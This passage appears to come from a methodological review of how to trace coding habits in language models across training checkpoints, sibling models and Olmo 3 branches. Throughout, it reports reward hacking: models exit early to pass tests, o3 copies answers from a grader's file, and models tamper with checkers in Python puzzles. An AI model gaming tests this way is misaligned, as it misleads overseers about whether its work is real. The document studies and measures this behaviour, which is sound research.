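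The researchers also fitted two straight lines that meet at step 200 and found a significant decline after it. Because step 200 was the observed peak, placing the join there biases the fit towards a rise before it and a fall after it. A fairer method would be to find the peak with half of the tasks and test it with the other half, or to write new tasks and run them on steps 175, 200 and 275.

### How much depends on the judge

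A bigger problem with this sweep is that a second judge may not support it. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers, and report that the two judges agreed least at the peak and most at the final model. They conclude that the final answers were easier to classify. The published counts suggest another explanation:

| Checkpoint | Cases found by GPT-4o | Answers cleared by GPT-4o | Answers on which both judges agreed |
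|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19 | 57 | 57 |
| DPO | 29 | 47 | 49 |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 41 | 42 |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 | 59 | 59 |
| Final | 9 | 67 | 67 |

The number of answers the judges agreed on almost equals the number GPT-4o cleared, as we would expect if Gemini had cleared nearly everything at every checkpoint. The average difference between their scores also fits this explanation, since it nearly equals GPT-4o's average score (both are 0.224 for the final model). The figures do not prove it, because a fault in recording Gemini's scores could have produced the same pattern. But if Gemini found hardly any cases, the rise and fall exist only in GPT-4o's judgements, and the high agreement at the end is little evidence that the labels are good. A sweep should therefore report each judge's own rate at every checkpoint as well as how often the judges agreed.

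The researchers' sampling settings could also have affected the trend. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and a Think model may still be reasoning at that point. If later checkpoints reason for longer, the text given to the judge will contain less of their final answers. The researchers also always took the most likely next token (a temperature of zero), and Ettinger and colleagues found that both Think models degenerate quickly at low temperatures. Some of the 76 answers may therefore be unfinished or repetitive, and the number of such answers could differ between checkpoints.

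The researchers checked whether the wording of the tasks explained the pattern, because 41 of the tasks use openly harmful language. The wording is the same at every checkpoint, so it could explain the pattern only if the model's reaction to it changed. They found no consistent change in that reaction.

### Sweeps of coding behaviour

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) compared coding behaviour early and late in a reinforcement learning run. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 as an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands over many turns. For each of 5,545 tasks, they removed a working feature from an existing codebase, and the model had to rebuild it so that hidden tests passed.

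| Behaviour | How they measured it | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Different read and search requests before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| Drafting | Share of written code that already appeared in the reasoning | 0.358 | 0.629 |
| Self-verification | Different checking commands after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |

Drafting was measured by searching the model's earlier reasoning for 16-character fragments of the code it wrote to files. Longer reasoning gives more chances for a match, especially for common lines such as imports. The model's attempts got longer during training, which could explain some of the rise in measured drafting, so a follow-up should also report matches per 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

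Drafting also increased on tasks from outside the training data. It rose from 0.304 to 0.653 on SWE-bench Pro, which involves repairing existing software, and from 0.106 to 0.361 on ProgramBench, which involves building whole programs. The number of turns on ProgramBench fell from 155 to 123, so more exploration and drafting did not always come with longer interactions.

Attempts in which the model wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task and checkpoint (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 6.6). This association doesn't show that the checks caused the passes, because an attempt that is going well may leave more room for checks. The association for drafting was smaller, at about 2 points, and its interval just included zero.

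Ye and colleagues did not include comparable tasks without code, so we can't tell from their results whether the model became more thorough specifically when coding. They do not announce a release of the checkpoints, so outsiders cannot add that comparison. The run is also poorly suited to studying test-gaming because, before training, they had an agent search for leaked solutions and removed the tasks where it could use one to avoid the intended work.

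Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tracked test-gaming through the steps of reinforcement learning. They built programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes, one of which lets a program exit with a success code before the tests run. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. They trained two Olmo models, starting from their Instruct-SFT checkpoints, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. All four learned to cheat in most settings.

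One run of the 32B Olmo model learned to cheat and then stopped, so a test of only its endpoints could have missed the cheating. Some checkpoints from these experiments are public. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested for wider misalignment only at a checkpoint they picked by hand, just after cheating peaked. This is a sensible way to study the effects of cheating, but such a checkpoint is not typical of its run. The experiments show that Olmo models can learn to cheat when the tasks allow it, but not that this happened in Ai2's own training.

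Researchers who run the training themselves can record the onset of cheating in much more detail. At every training step, *SimHack* (2026) labels each of the model's answers to programming problems as a hack, a correct solution or something else. It also samples each problem before training starts, 1,024 times for one loophole and 256 times for the other. If a model cheats once in 500 answers, 1,024 samples have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one cheat, while 16 samples have a 3 per cent chance. With too few samples, a habit that was rare at first can seem to appear suddenly.

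Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested 13 training checkpoints of the 1B OLMo 2 model on school mathematics problems. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, but at the start it could already solve 94.5 per cent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. If coding habits behave the same way, the onset a study reports will depend on how many answers it samples.

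A sweep of the released RL-Zero Code checkpoints could start with answers from existing ability tests. In one task that Yang and colleagues describe, the model must count the elements of a list that are lists, but every element in the examples is a list. Three of four answers at step 1,950 returned the total number of elements, which fits the examples but fails on mixed lists. Yang and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and a model that misread the task would write the same program. Scoring all answers at all 19 checkpoints for this kind of shortcut would show whether it becomes more or less common.

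Such a sweep would also need prompts without code at every step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested how well five RL-Zero Code checkpoints recalled information from the prompt, which is not a coding task. Recall fell from 59 to 51 per cent over 2,400 steps. Training only on code can therefore coincide with changes on other tasks, and the context gap can change because the rate on plain prompts changes, even when the rate on coding prompts stays the same.

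## Comparisons of models that share a starting point

Most developers release no checkpoints from inside a training stage, but some release several finished models that they trained from the same weights. Researchers can compare these siblings to see whether different training led to different habits. Suppose the starting model shows a behaviour at rate S, and its two descendants show it at rates A and B. Then

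A − B = (A − S) − (B − S)

Each bracket is the change along one branch. Because S cancels out, a habit that both siblings inherited unchanged cannot explain a difference between them. But the difference doesn't show which branch changed. If one sibling cheats more, it may have learned to cheat, or the other may have learned not to. Telling these apart requires measuring the starting model.

### An agent benchmark with shortcuts

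Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used this design to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to game their tasks. The study covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share a starting point. Each model worked as an agent that could run shell commands and Python code, and read and write files.

The tasks fall into four families: preparing data and training a predictive model on it, finding the cause of a fault in server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Each family has six steps. Every task has an honest solution, but the model can also reach files that public benchmarks often leave in the workspace, such as grading scripts. One task requires extracting certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 instead used two commands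 to find a file meant for the grader and copy the answers from it.

Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so o3's copied answer counted as both correct and an exploit. For correctness, a grader outside the agent's reach recalculates the results, partly on hidden data. For exploitation, fixed rules search the record of commands and file changes for six kinds of behaviour:

- using leaked answers;
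- tampering with the scorer;
- skipping or faking required steps;
- satisfying a checker's format without the content;
- tailoring the work to visible checks;
- disrupting the evaluation.

V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). In every family, R1-Zero's rate was between 12 and 16 per cent and V3's was below 1 per cent. The two models completed similar shares of the tasks correctly (77.8 and 81.2 per cent), so a difference in ability probably explains little of the gap.

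V3's exact rate of 0.6 per cent is less trustworthy than the existence of a large gap. The published intervals fit 275 observations per model, made up of 40 task instances with six steps each and 35 chains, in which the model does several steps in sequence. Even if all 35 chains came from one family, the smallest possible rate above zero in that family would be 1 in 95, or about 1.1 per cent. V3's four family rates are all lower than this, ranging from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Weighting or extra runs could explain the discrepancy.

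The observations are also not fully independent, because steps of the same instance share data. Counting each instance and each chain only once would widen the interval for R1-Zero to roughly 7 to 24 per cent.

Thaman checked the rules by reading 50 runs the rules had flagged and 50 they had not. Three flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. With a sample of 50, however, up to about 6 per cent of all unflagged runs could still contain exploits. That is ten times V3's reported rate, so the check supports R1-Zero's high rate better than V3's low one.

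On harder versions of the tasks, which had more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts, V3's cheating rate rose to 3.9 per cent and R1-Zero's to 22.3 per cent. The gap grew from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 23 to 6, so R1-Zero cheats 23 times as often as V3 only on tasks of a particular difficulty. The rate also depends on the environment. When Thaman moved the grader's files out of reach and made the checks stricter, the average rate across all models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no loss of correct results.

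### Two recipes from one base

The abstract calls the DeepSeek pair a "controlled sibling comparison", and Thaman describes V3's post-training as focused on SFT and R1-Zero's as reinforcement learning from the base model. In the body of the paper, Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is observational and that the whole of post-training differs. DeepSeek's own reports, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), show how much:

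| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | V3-Base | V3-Base |
| SFT | Yes, with reasoning data from R1-series models | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, for 10,400 steps |
| Rewards | Included V3's own votes on answers that no simple check could score | Correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, plus a required format |

Both models were trained with reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, V3 was trained with the same algorithm, GRPO. Because neither model was trained without reinforcement learning, comparing them cannot isolate its effect and can only show how two complete training recipes differ.

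R1-Zero's coding rewards came from running its programs against prepared tests, which could have taught it to look for whatever passes. V3's SFT and its training on judged answers could also have suppressed a tendency that V3-Base already had. R1-Zero also reasons at length before it answers, which gives it more opportunity to notice a shortcut. All three explanations could be true at once. If V3-Base exploited shortcuts in 10 per cent of cases (an invented figure), R1-Zero's training would have added about 4 percentage points and V3's would have removed more than 9.

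Thaman did not test V3-Base, which would probably need worked examples to act as an agent. The full DeepSeek-R1 would be easier to add. DeepSeek also trained it from V3-Base, but with SFT before each of two rounds of reinforcement learning and preference rewards in the last 400 steps. If R1 had a rate close to V3's, rewards for passing tests alone would not be enough to produce R1-Zero's behaviour.

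Thaman also finds that at the other three companies, models with more emphasis on reasoning had higher rates, for example 11.8 per cent for o3 against 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Outsiders can't verify that these models share starting weights. At Anthropic, the older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the higher rate (3.9 per cent, against none for Claude Sonnet 4.5), so improvements in later training could explain that difference just as well.

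### Python puzzles with a visible checker

A second comparison, published as a blog post, covers about 80 open-weight models. Each model answered 250 Python puzzles, ten times each. Each puzzle is a checking function, and the model must write a program whose result the function accepts. The prompt asked for a correct, efficient solution and included two honest examples. Models that cheated mostly altered the checker or its surroundings, or returned an object that gave false values for its own properties.

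In every model family compared, the reasoning variant gamed the checker more often than the variant without reasoning, by a factor of 2.0 to 22.8, with a median of about 3.5. Most of the 80 models hardly cheated, and 10 to 15 of them accounted for nearly all the cases. Some fairly capable models rarely cheated, so programming skill doesn't necessarily lead to cheating.

The researchers detected cheats with a program that analyses the structure of the submitted code and flags seven kinds of suspicious operation. It correctly classified all the hand-labelled examples, 70 cheats and 26 honest solutions. But the researchers had refined the program on those same examples, so the perfect score does not show how well it handles new code.

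For many models, the detector flags few of the 2,500 answers, so it cannot be raising many false alarms on code written in those models' styles. However, reasoning variants may write more elaborate code, and honest programs can also contain some of the flagged operations. Labelling a fresh sample of answers from both variants in each pair would be a fairer test.

Some of the puzzles were also unsolvable, because the researchers had generated them before they built the detector. An honest model can only fail such a puzzle or report the problem. Unsolvable puzzles are therefore useful for provoking cheating, but a few of them could account for most of the flagged answers. With ten answers per puzzle, 100 flagged answers could come from as few as ten puzzles. Separate rates for solvable and unsolvable puzzles would show whether a reasoning variant also cheats when an honest solution exists.

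The pairs also mix two different comparisons. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 is a single model that can answer with or without reasoning, and its ratio was 11.8. Its two "variants" share all their weights, so differences in training cannot explain any of that increase. Switching reasoning on can evidently have a larger effect than the whole difference between the variants in most other pairs. When the variants have different weights, the ratio combines the effects of training and of reasoning before the answer.

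For DeepSeek, the puzzle study compared V3.1 with a version of R1 and found a ratio of 2.0, far below the 23 for V3 and R1-Zero in Thaman's standard tasks. The two comparisons used different models and tasks, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show that the ratio for one pair of sibling models poorly predicts the ratio for another, even when both pairs come from the same company.

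### Where the rise in Phi-4 happened

Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, has the largest ratios in the puzzle study. Microsoft trained a reasoning model from it and then a second from the first, so there is a checkpoint after each stage. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages.

| Model | Training step that produced it | Subjects | Flagged answers |
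|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Starting point, already post-trained as an assistant | General | 5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | SFT on more than 1.4 million responses from OpenAI's o3-mini | Mathematics, coding, logic puzzles and safety | 102 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90 steps of reinforcement learning | Mathematics only | 114 |

Each model gave 2,500 answers, so these counts correspond to 0.2, 4.1 and 4.6 per cent. Of the 109 additional cases, 97 (89 per cent) appeared with the SFT step. The other 12 could easily be noise, because the difference between counts of 102 and 114 would have a standard error of about 15 even if every answer were independent.

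The reinforcement learning used about 6,000 problems from a set that, according to Abdin and colleagues, contained no coding exercises. The reward depended on the correctness, length and format of mathematical answers and on avoiding repetition. Neither step rewarded the model for passing programming tests, so such rewards cannot have directly caused the rise between Phi-4 and its reasoning models. A reasoning model's test-gaming therefore does not have to come from its own reinforcement learning.

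Reinforcement learning could still be the indirect source. OpenAI used it to train o3-mini, which exploited shortcuts in 7.1 per cent of cases in Thaman's benchmark. If o3-mini's responses to coding prompts contained similar shortcuts, Phi-4-reasoning could have learned them by imitation. Checking this would require the SFT data.

The other obvious explanation is that SFT taught Phi-4 to reason at length before answering, which gave it more chances to find an exploit. The Microsoft team noticed that the model began writing explicit reasoning sections very early in SFT, while its accuracy kept improving throughout. Checkpoints from this stage could help separate the two explanations. If cheating jumped as soon as the reasoning sections appeared, that would suggest the new way of answering was enough to cause it, while a gradual rise would fit a habit or skill that took longer to learn.

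The later step gives slight evidence that length alone does not explain the flagged answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus writes about 1.5 times as many tokens as Phi-4-reasoning on average, yet it had only slightly more flagged answers. But the difference in length is smaller on coding tasks, so Phi-4-reasoning-plus may not have reasoned much longer on these puzzles.

### What a condition without code would add

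Neither Thaman's benchmark nor the puzzle study has a matched condition without code or tools, so neither measures a context gap. Even the log-analysis tasks take place in a programming environment, and every puzzle asks for a Python program. The studies show that some models game coding tasks more than related models do, but the same models might also copy a visible answer key in a history quiz.

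A matched version of Thaman's log task could give the model a long set of meeting notes and ask which members attended every meeting. The prompt would contain the notes, an instruction to work from them, and a page meant only for the marker that gives the answer, all as text. The model would have no tools. Reading a page already in the prompt takes less initiative than opening a file, so a second coding version should also put the leaked answer directly in the prompt.

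### Branches from one base model

The Olmo 3 branches allow a better-controlled comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* is the best available example to follow. It uses 13 checkpoints: the base model, three from Think, three from Instruct and six from RL-Zero, including two versions each of the Code and Math runs. It runs the Think checkpoints both with and without reasoning, which separates some effects of the weights from those of reasoning before the answer.

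To measure variety, the study converts each of K answers to the same prompt into a vector e that represents its meaning and calculates

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

The cosine is 1 when two answers have the same vector and lower when they differ. D is therefore 0 if all the answers are equivalent in meaning. These are its values on three coding benchmarks. The first two require writing short programs, and CRUXEval requires predicting what a given program returns.

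| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.411 | 0.291 | 0.239 |
| Think, final | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Think, final, thinking suppressed | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Instruct, final | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| RL-Zero Math | 0.421 | 0.274 | 0.222 |
| RL-Zero Code | 0.464 | 0.238 | 0.149 |

Think and Instruct lost most of the base model's variety, while the RL-Zero branches kept most of it. On the program-writing benchmarks, nearly all of the loss happened at SFT. On CRUXEval, Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same variety but lost it at different stages. Think fell to 0.095 at SFT, while Instruct was still at 0.218 after SFT and dropped to 0.068 at DPO.

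Averaged over the three benchmarks, RL-Zero Code kept 90 per cent of the base model's variety and RL-Zero Math kept 97 per cent. The researchers conclude that pass-or-fail rewards for code narrow the range of solutions more than other rewards do. The individual benchmarks only partly support this, since variety under code rewards fell on MBPP and CRUXEval but rose on HumanEval. MBPP is more reliable than the other two because it hardly overlaps with Olmo 3's post-training data, while HumanEval and CRUXEval overlap with it noticeably.

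Variety can fall without a change in style, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. When the researchers looked only at correct programs, 38 per cent of the loss of variety remained on MBPP and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval. A study of needless comments or missing introductions could also separate correct from incorrect programs, because a branch that solves more problems may change the measured rate of these habits just by producing fewer failed attempts.

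Suppressing the reasoning did not restore variety on the coding tasks, and on HumanEval it roughly halved what was left. In the researchers' own figures for summaries of Reddit posts, however, suppressing the final Think model's reasoning doubled its variety from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This conflicts with their report that variety did not recover on any task, and with their conclusion that the loss lies in the weights. The quality of the summaries also fell without reasoning, so some of the added variety may just come from bad summaries. Still, suppressing reasoning had opposite effects on writing programs and summarising text, which a study with only coding prompts would have missed.

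### How the branches could test a coding disposition

To test whether rewards for passing tests make a model more likely to game tests specifically in coding contexts, a researcher could compare RL-Zero Code and RL-Zero Math with their shared base model. All three would receive the same pairs of prompts, one asking for a function with visible tests and the other for a calculation with visible expected totals. The Math branch matters because it also went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but without coding rewards. Suppose the rates of gaming were as follows (all invented):

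| Model | Coding prompts | Plain prompts | Context gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| RL-Zero Math | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| RL-Zero Code | 15% | 7% | 8 points |

On coding prompts alone, the Code branch games the tests 13 points more often than the base model. But 5 of those points also appear on plain prompts, and the Math branch's gap grew by 1 point without any coding rewards. The estimate for what is particular to the Code branch in coding contexts is therefore

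(8 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 7 points

The base model's gap cancels out of this calculation, as S did at the start, but it is still worth measuring. If the base gap were 8 points, the Code branch would have kept an existing difference and the Math branch would have lost most of it.

The plain prompts in this design involve calculation, which the Math branch was trained on. If rewards for mathematics made that branch game the calculation prompts more often, its context gap would shrink and the estimate for the Code branch would be too high. Researchers could test for this by adding plain prompts about something neither branch trained on, such as sorting historical events by date with the expected order visible.

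The two branches also learned from different problems, which may vary in difficulty and in how easily a model can pass their checks without solving them. A researcher could choose step checkpoints after similar numbers of training steps, so that neither branch has trained for much longer than the other. Each run also has a second version. If both Code versions have a larger gap than both Math versions, an accident of a single run becomes a less likely explanation, though two runs per reward are still very few.

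## What a difference between stages says about its cause

RL-Zero Code and RL-Zero Math make a good comparison because they differ mainly in their problems and rewards. Most pairs of released checkpoints differ in far more than that. A stage turns one set of weights, θ, into the next, θ′:

θ′ = T(θ; data, objective, settings, chance)

Settings include the learning rate and the length limit, and chance covers random choices such as the order of the examples. If B(θ) is the rate of a coding habit at a checkpoint, a study of released models measures B(θ′) − B(θ). That difference is the combined effect of everything in the brackets on that particular predecessor in that run.

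Suppose a stage changes k components, and each of them could have kept its old form. There are then 2ᵏ possible versions of the stage, or 64 for six components, and a release shows at most two of them, with nothing changed and with everything changed. These invented rates show how little that reveals, even with only two components:

| What is really going on | Nothing changed | New data only | New objective only | Both changed |
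|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data cause the whole fall | 30% | 18% | 30% | 18% |
| The objective partly offsets the data | 30% | 10% | 38% | 18% |
| Only the combination has an effect | 30% | 30% | 30% | 18% |

A release contains only the figures in the outer two columns, which are the same in every row. Even the "nothing changed" column is an approximation, because it uses the earlier checkpoint, which was saved before the stage began. An exact baseline would be that checkpoint after an equal amount of further training of the old kind.

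Ettinger and colleagues tested one of the missing combinations, though they measured ability rather than a habit. They trained a development version of the 7B Think-SFT model to imitate the preferred responses from the DPO data. Its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and its LiveCodeBench score from 67.0 to 55.1. When they instead used DPO to contrast the same responses with the rejected ones, the scores rose to 72.9 and 72.6. Imitating the preferred responses, which came from Qwen3 32B, made the model worse, but someone who had only the SFT and DPO checkpoints might have credited the gain to the quality of those responses.

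### From Think-SFT to Think-DPO

The released transition changes at least eight things. For the 7B model, they are:

| Component | Think-SFT | Think-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Imitate a response | Favour one response over another |
| Coding prompts | 70% Python algorithm problems | 57% Python algorithm problems, 43% from two collections that Think-SFT does not list |
| Source of the responses to learn from | QwQ-32B for most coding prompts | Qwen3 32B |
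| Check on those responses | Tests for most of the code | Filters for topic and for claims to be another model |
| Rejected responses | None | Qwen3 0.6B |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Amount of training | 2.27 million examples, two passes | 150,000 pairs, one pass |
| Longest sequence | 32K tokens | 16K tokens |

Suppose the share of coding answers that are bare code falls from 40 to 25 per cent at this stage (these figures are also invented). At least five explanations would fit, and each implies a prediction whose failure would count against it.

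| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Preferred coding responses had introductions more often than rejected ones | DPO on pairs that match in this respect leaves the rate near 40% |
| Qwen3's style replaced QwQ's | Other marks of QwQ's coding style fade too, and imitating the preferred responses is enough to lower the rate |
| Answers became longer in general | Answers to plain prompts gain introductions as well, so the context gap hardly changes |
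| The model became better at coding | The fall disappears on problems that both checkpoints solve reliably |
| Any further training wears the habit away | A little more SFT on the old data lowers the rate too |

Anyone can test the predictions about length and ability on the released models. Ability is a serious candidate for the cause, since the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 67.8 to 75.1 between these checkpoints. Testing the other explanations would mostly require training runs that nobody has published.

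Counting introductions in the preference pairs would not establish the cause, because DPO can shift a habit in the opposite direction from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. This happened with the remarks about testing that Bharadwaj and Kirk counted.

### A habit can start before it shows

A habit may have begun before the stage at which it is first measured, because a small sample can miss a rare habit. If a base model games tests in 0.5 per cent of its answers and SFT multiplies the odds by 20, the rate rises to about 9 per cent, and SFT may seem to have created a habit that it only strengthened.

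Small influences from midtraining can survive all of post-training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed this for memorised text in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the midtraining of the 1B OLMo 2 model, but added one document, chosen by coin toss, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. AI2's released run used the same seed and otherwise the same data, so it shows what the model would have been like without the added documents. A single exposure raised a document's log-probability by 0.022 per token on average, and 89 per cent of that effect remained after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

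The experiment also contains a real case of effects that offset each other. Memorisation of documents inserted before step 4,000 of midtraining peaked at 0.084, and 21 per cent of that remained at the end. For documents inserted after step 20,000, it peaked at 0.022 and 82 per cent remained. Both final values work out at about 0.018, so the final checkpoint alone would suggest that timing made no difference. In fact, a high learning rate had made the early documents' effect stronger, and the longer training that followed had removed more of it.

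If 3,000 independent answers from an earlier checkpoint contain no case of the behaviour, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate at that checkpoint is below 0.1 per cent on the tested prompts. Other prompts might still produce it, so it is safer to describe the behaviour as "first seen after SFT" than as "created by SFT".

### The same stage after a different predecessor

The effect of RLVR can depend on the checkpoint it starts from. Ettinger and colleagues ran RLVR for 1,000 steps on a 7B SFT checkpoint and on a 7B DPO checkpoint. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 67.8 to 70.7 when RLVR started from the SFT checkpoint, but fell from 75.1 to 73.4 when it started from the DPO checkpoint.

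The result warrants some caution because the developers evaluated each model once, and the released Think model scored 75.2 after 1,400 steps, almost exactly the same as its DPO checkpoint. The two runs also used slightly different problems, because the developers removed the ones each starting model already solved easily. This difference probably matters little, since the SFT model did about as well with the problems chosen for the DPO model.

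Differences of this kind can persist across repeated training runs. *PRIOR* (2026) gave a vision-language model two different versions of SFT and then the same reinforcement learning, with three seeds for each version. Accuracy with tools averaged 69.6 per cent after one version and 67.5 per cent after the other, and the same version led in all three runs. This result concerns ability outside coding, but a habit could depend on the preceding training stage in the same way. Reinforcement learning can amplify test-gaming only if the starting model sometimes games tests, so RL-Zero's effect on the base model is a poor guide to what the same rewards do after SFT and DPO.

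A claim about a stage should name the checkpoint it started from. In Olmo 3, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero Code were all rewarded for passing tests, but each started from a different checkpoint. If test-gaming rose in all three, the starting checkpoint would matter less to the explanation. If it rose in only one, the starting checkpoint would be one of several possible reasons, since the runs also used different problems.

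### One run of each stage

If the prompts in a test contribute a standard error of s and a stage's effect has a standard deviation of σ between runs, an estimate of the typical effect from one run has a standard error of √(s² + σ²). With s at 1 point and σ at 3, that is about 3.2 points. Even an unlimited number of prompts would reduce it only to 3, and estimating σ requires more than one run.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation for pretraining in *PolyPythias*. They trained nine new copies of each of the five smallest models in Pythia, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI. These models have 14 to 410 million parameters. The copies differed in their initial weights and in how the training text was split into batches. Of the 50 runs, including the originals, only two had clearly unusual accuracy.

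The copies agreed much less on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25 per cent, they gave the same answer on about five questions in eight. A coding habit could likewise have a stable overall rate while the prompts that trigger it change from run to run. However, these models are far smaller than Olmo 3 and had no post-training.

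Results for reinforcement learning are mixed. *Why2Speak* (2026) scores how much a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. Three runs with a reward for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed. Scores varied more between runs than between the two rewards being compared.

The seed mattered much less in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which concerns code. The paper trained models under three rules for choosing which tests to keep, with three seeds per rule at both 7B and 32B. The strictest rule always produced more programs that exceeded their resource limits. At 32B, 61.7 per cent of its programs were correct, compared with 61.6 per cent under the rule that kept every test, so the rule changed how programs failed but not how often. That change was stable across seeds, and it is close to what researchers would look for in a study of coding habits.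 Evidently, σ has to be measured separately for each behaviour.

Which training runs need repeating depends on the claim. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with 43 pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, in which the pretraining seed explained 73.6 per cent of the variation in how well fine-tuning generalised. Repeating DPO ten times from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint would show how reliably DPO changes that model, but it might miss most of the variation expected in other models.

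AI2 released midtraining runs of the 1B OLMo 2 model with three different seeds. Outsiders can measure a coding habit at the end of each run to get a first indication of whether it depends heavily on the order of the data, without training anything themselves.

### Selected checkpoints and closed models

Olmo 3's developers chose among candidate DPO models, and that choice could have shifted a habit nobody looked at. Suppose the scores of five candidates vary at random around the same average. The winner's score will be about 1.16 standard deviations above that average. If a coding habit correlates with the score at 0.5, its expected rate in the winner shifts by 0.58 of the rate's standard deviation.

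This matters for claims about what DPO does, because the discarded candidates received DPO too, but it doesn't affect descriptions of the released model. The developers could settle the question by publishing the habit's rate in all of those candidates, without releasing any weights.

Findings from open models may also not apply to closed ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk say it is unclear whether their own results do, since Olmo's training is quite different from that of current frontier models. Studying an open pipeline can show that a certain kind of training can produce a habit, and it can supply prompts to try on a closed model. If the closed model shows the same habit, it may still have a different cause.

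### What observation can rule out

Timing can rule out explanations even when it can't identify the right one, as when it ruled out DPO and RLVR as the origin of Tülu 3's bare code. Similarly, a model cannot have learned a coding habit directly from a stage whose data contains no code, though that stage may have altered the habit by changing the model's general style. This argument is safer after searching the data for code, because datasets classed as something else can contain it. Most responses in NuminaMath, which counts as mathematics in Tülu 3's SFT mixture, use a Python library.

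Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 come from the same long reinforcement learning run, and comparing them leaves even fewer alternative explanations. Coding ability barely changed between the two releases, with HumanEval+ going from 91.4 to 91.5 and LiveCodeBench from 83.5 to 83.3, so greater skill would poorly explain a change in a coding habit. Checkpoint selection is also less of a concern, because the developers stopped at step 2,300 for lack of computing power, while performance was still improving. More reinforcement learning would therefore be the obvious cause of any clear change in the habit.

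A negative control, which is a behaviour that the suspected cause should not affect, can help with the separate question of whether the coding tests were responsible. The safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 between the two releases, although none of the datasets in this run was devoted to safety and a researcher who suspects the coding tests might expect no change. Something in the run, perhaps the judge that scored chat answers, changed the model's behaviour well beyond programming. It could have changed a coding habit as well, which weakens the case that the tests were responsible.

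If a habit appears at the same stage in two pipelines, that is also evidence that this kind of stage tends to produce it, but only to the extent that the pipelines are independent. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 share a developer and some SFT examples, so the same mistake in the data could give both models the habit. Finding it at the same stage in another team's model, trained on data from other sources, would be much stronger evidence.

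### Difference-in-differences

Economists often face a similar problem when they study policies that were not randomly assigned. One method they use is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by the policy with the change in an unaffected group. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Pythia's checkpoints to estimate how much the models memorise.

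They define memorisation as the effect of training on a passage on how well the model predicts that passage. The comparison they would like to make is with the same model at the same step, had it never seen the passage, but that model does not exist. Simply comparing the passage before and after training overstates memorisation, because the model gets better at predicting text in general. They therefore subtract the improvement on passages that the model never trained on:

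effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

T is the average log-probability of the trained passages, and U is the average for the untrained ones. The subscript 1 marks the last checkpoint before training on the passages, and 2 marks a later one. In an invented example, T rises by 20 and U by 12, so the estimated effect is 8.

The estimate is valid under two assumptions. The first is that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. The second, known as parallel trends, is that without training on the trained passages, the model would have improved on them by as much as it did on the untrained ones, though the two groups may start at different levels. Parallel trends is plausible for Pythia because its developers shuffled the text at random, so the passages in one batch are much like those in any other.

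Lesci and colleagues followed 14,300 training passages and 2,000 untrained ones through 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the 70-million-parameter model had no lasting memorisation. At the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorised the most recent passages best.

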